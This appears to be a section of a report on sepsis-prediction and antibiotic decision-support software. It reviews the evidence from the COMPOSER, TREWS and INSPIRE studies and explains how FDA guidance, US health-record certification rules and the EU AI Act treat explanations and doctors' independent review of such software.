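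COMPOSER is a neural network at the University of California San Diego that predicts sepsis and alerts emergency nurses. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared patients with sepsis treated before and after its introduction in two emergency departments, 6,217 in all. They estimated that the share who died in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points and the share who received the full set of recommended sepsis treatments rose by 5 points.

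Follow-up after COMPOSER's introduction lasted only about five months. Changes in staffing, training or the mix of patients could have contributed to the improvement, although the team adjusted for several of them. Even if COMPOSER caused the whole improvement, the alert alone could have produced it. Nurses received the alert and the leading inputs together, so no group received only one of them.

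In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System (TREWS) at five US hospitals. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they received any antibiotics. The death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did, after adjustment for how sick the patients were.

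Every patient in that comparison had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow or absent ones, and the two groups may differ in ways the records don't show. An alert is easier to confirm when the patient has obvious sepsis, and a ward with enough nurses probably responds faster and gives better care overall. Bhargava and colleagues note that reviewers have criticised both the choice of control group and the system's false positives. The leading inputs may have helped clinicians confirm alerts, but clinicians who ignored an alert had access to the same inputs.

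The INSPIRE trials are stronger evidence that software can change antibiotic prescribing, because the researchers randomly assigned hospitals to the programme or to routine practice. One trial covered urinary infections, and a companion trial in pneumonia reported a 28.4% reduction in extended-spectrum treatment. The prompts gave the patient's low risk as the reason for recommending a standard drug, and the published descriptions don't mention a chart showing how much each input contributed.

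Prescribing can therefore improve a great deal without a feature attribution chart, but the trials can't show whether adding one would have made the prompts work better or worse.

A hospital group could test the chart in the same way, by giving every hospital the prompts and adding the contributions in a randomly chosen half of the hospitals. It would need to measure both broad antibiotic use and undertreated infections, since a chart that made doctors accept every prompt could reduce the first while increasing the second.

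### The US rule on independent review

Since 2016, US law has exempted some decision support software from regulation as a medical device if doctors can check its reasoning. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) lists four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's test results or published guidelines. It must support or make recommendations to a health professional. It must also be intended to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

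The latest official interpretation is the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January. It is a set of recommendations, and developers may meet the legal condition in other ways. A list of contributions covers only part of what the FDA recommends providing for independent review:

| Information for the doctor | What a list of contributions provides |
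|---|---|
| The intended users and patients | Nothing |
| The inputs, why they are relevant and how good the data must be | The names of the inputs |
| How the developer built and tested the model, and on whom | Nothing |
| Missing or unexpected values for this patient | Only what the display marks |
| How the software applied its logic to this patient | The direction and size of each input's effect |

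Contributions help most with the last row. The FDA's examples of patient-specific logic include matching a patient's data to the criteria in a guideline, which a doctor can check against the guideline itself. If the software shows that recent antibiotic use contributed 15 points, she can confirm that the patient took antibiotics three weeks ago, but she has nothing comparable to check the 15 points against. A supplier who offered only a list of contributions would have a weak case for the exemption.

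The FDA also recommends that the inputs include all material information. A drug recommendation made without allergy information could fail on this point, even if the software explained it clearly.

The guidance uses antibiotics as an example. The agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a specific FDA-approved antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, as long as only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that also analyses laboratory spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection remains a device.

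Often several antibiotics are reasonable, and a supplier would then take less regulatory risk by offering a list of options, because the FDA treats a list as support for a decision rather than a directive. A list may not be the better design, however, because doctors in the experiment with difficult sepsis cases did somewhat better with a single recommendation, although neither format was significantly better than no advice.

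Urgency can also remove the exemption. The FDA considers that a doctor making a critical, time-sensitive decision probably won't have time to review the basis of the advice. It also says that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, and cites one 2004 conference paper on the subject. The reasoning is plausible, and it fits the switching experiment, in which participants made little use of optional explanations even when unhurried. But one old paper is weak evidence for a distinction with such large consequences for suppliers.

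Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time critical". At a March meeting, the agency's presenters said that software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is a device, but that neither a prediction of harm within 24 hours nor use in intensive care is automatically time critical (FDA, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, 2026). The same antibiotic software might therefore qualify as a non-device for a stable patient with a urinary infection but not for one in septic shock, who should ideally have antibiotics within an hour.

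The presenters also said the FDA doesn't recommend a specific way to test whether doctors can independently review advice. A useful test would include wrong recommendations and measure how many the doctors catch. Otherwise, a supplier could meet the condition with a display that doctors like and can describe correctly, but that doesn't help them disagree with wrong advice.

### Certification of US hospital records

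Separate US rules apply to companies seeking federal certification for their electronic health record software. Since January 2025, certified products that supply predictive decision support have had to give users access to 31 kinds of information about each model. These include its purpose, inputs and training data, how well it performed in outside tests, whether anyone checked it for fairness, and how the developer keeps it up to date.

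This information describes the model as a whole, so a list of contributions for one patient would meet almost none of the requirement. Some of it would help a hospital choose a product more than contributions would. If a resistance model has never been tested outside the hospital that built it, a buyer should know that before looking at any patient's chart. In December 2025, however, the US health department proposed removing these requirements, so hospitals should ask suppliers for the information directly instead of relying on certification.

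### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs assessment by an outside body. That includes most software that advises doctors on diagnosis or treatment. The supplier must make the system transparent enough for a hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known limitations and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output.

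The Act also requires human oversight by people who can interpret the output correctly, stay aware of the risk of over-reliance, and disregard or override the system. A list of contributions could help with interpretation, especially if it came with training and clear labels. It wouldn't provide the accuracy figures, and the experiments with wrong advice suggest that an explanation can sometimes make doctors less likely to override the system. To show that its chart supports oversight, a supplier would need evidence that doctors override wrong advice more often with the chart than without it.

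As passed in 2024, the Act applies these high-risk duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this until as late as 2 August 2028. With either deadline, a hospital buying such software in December 2026 can't yet rely on them, although EU medical device law already applies. The hospital can write the same demands into the contract, including a test with deliberately wrong advice.
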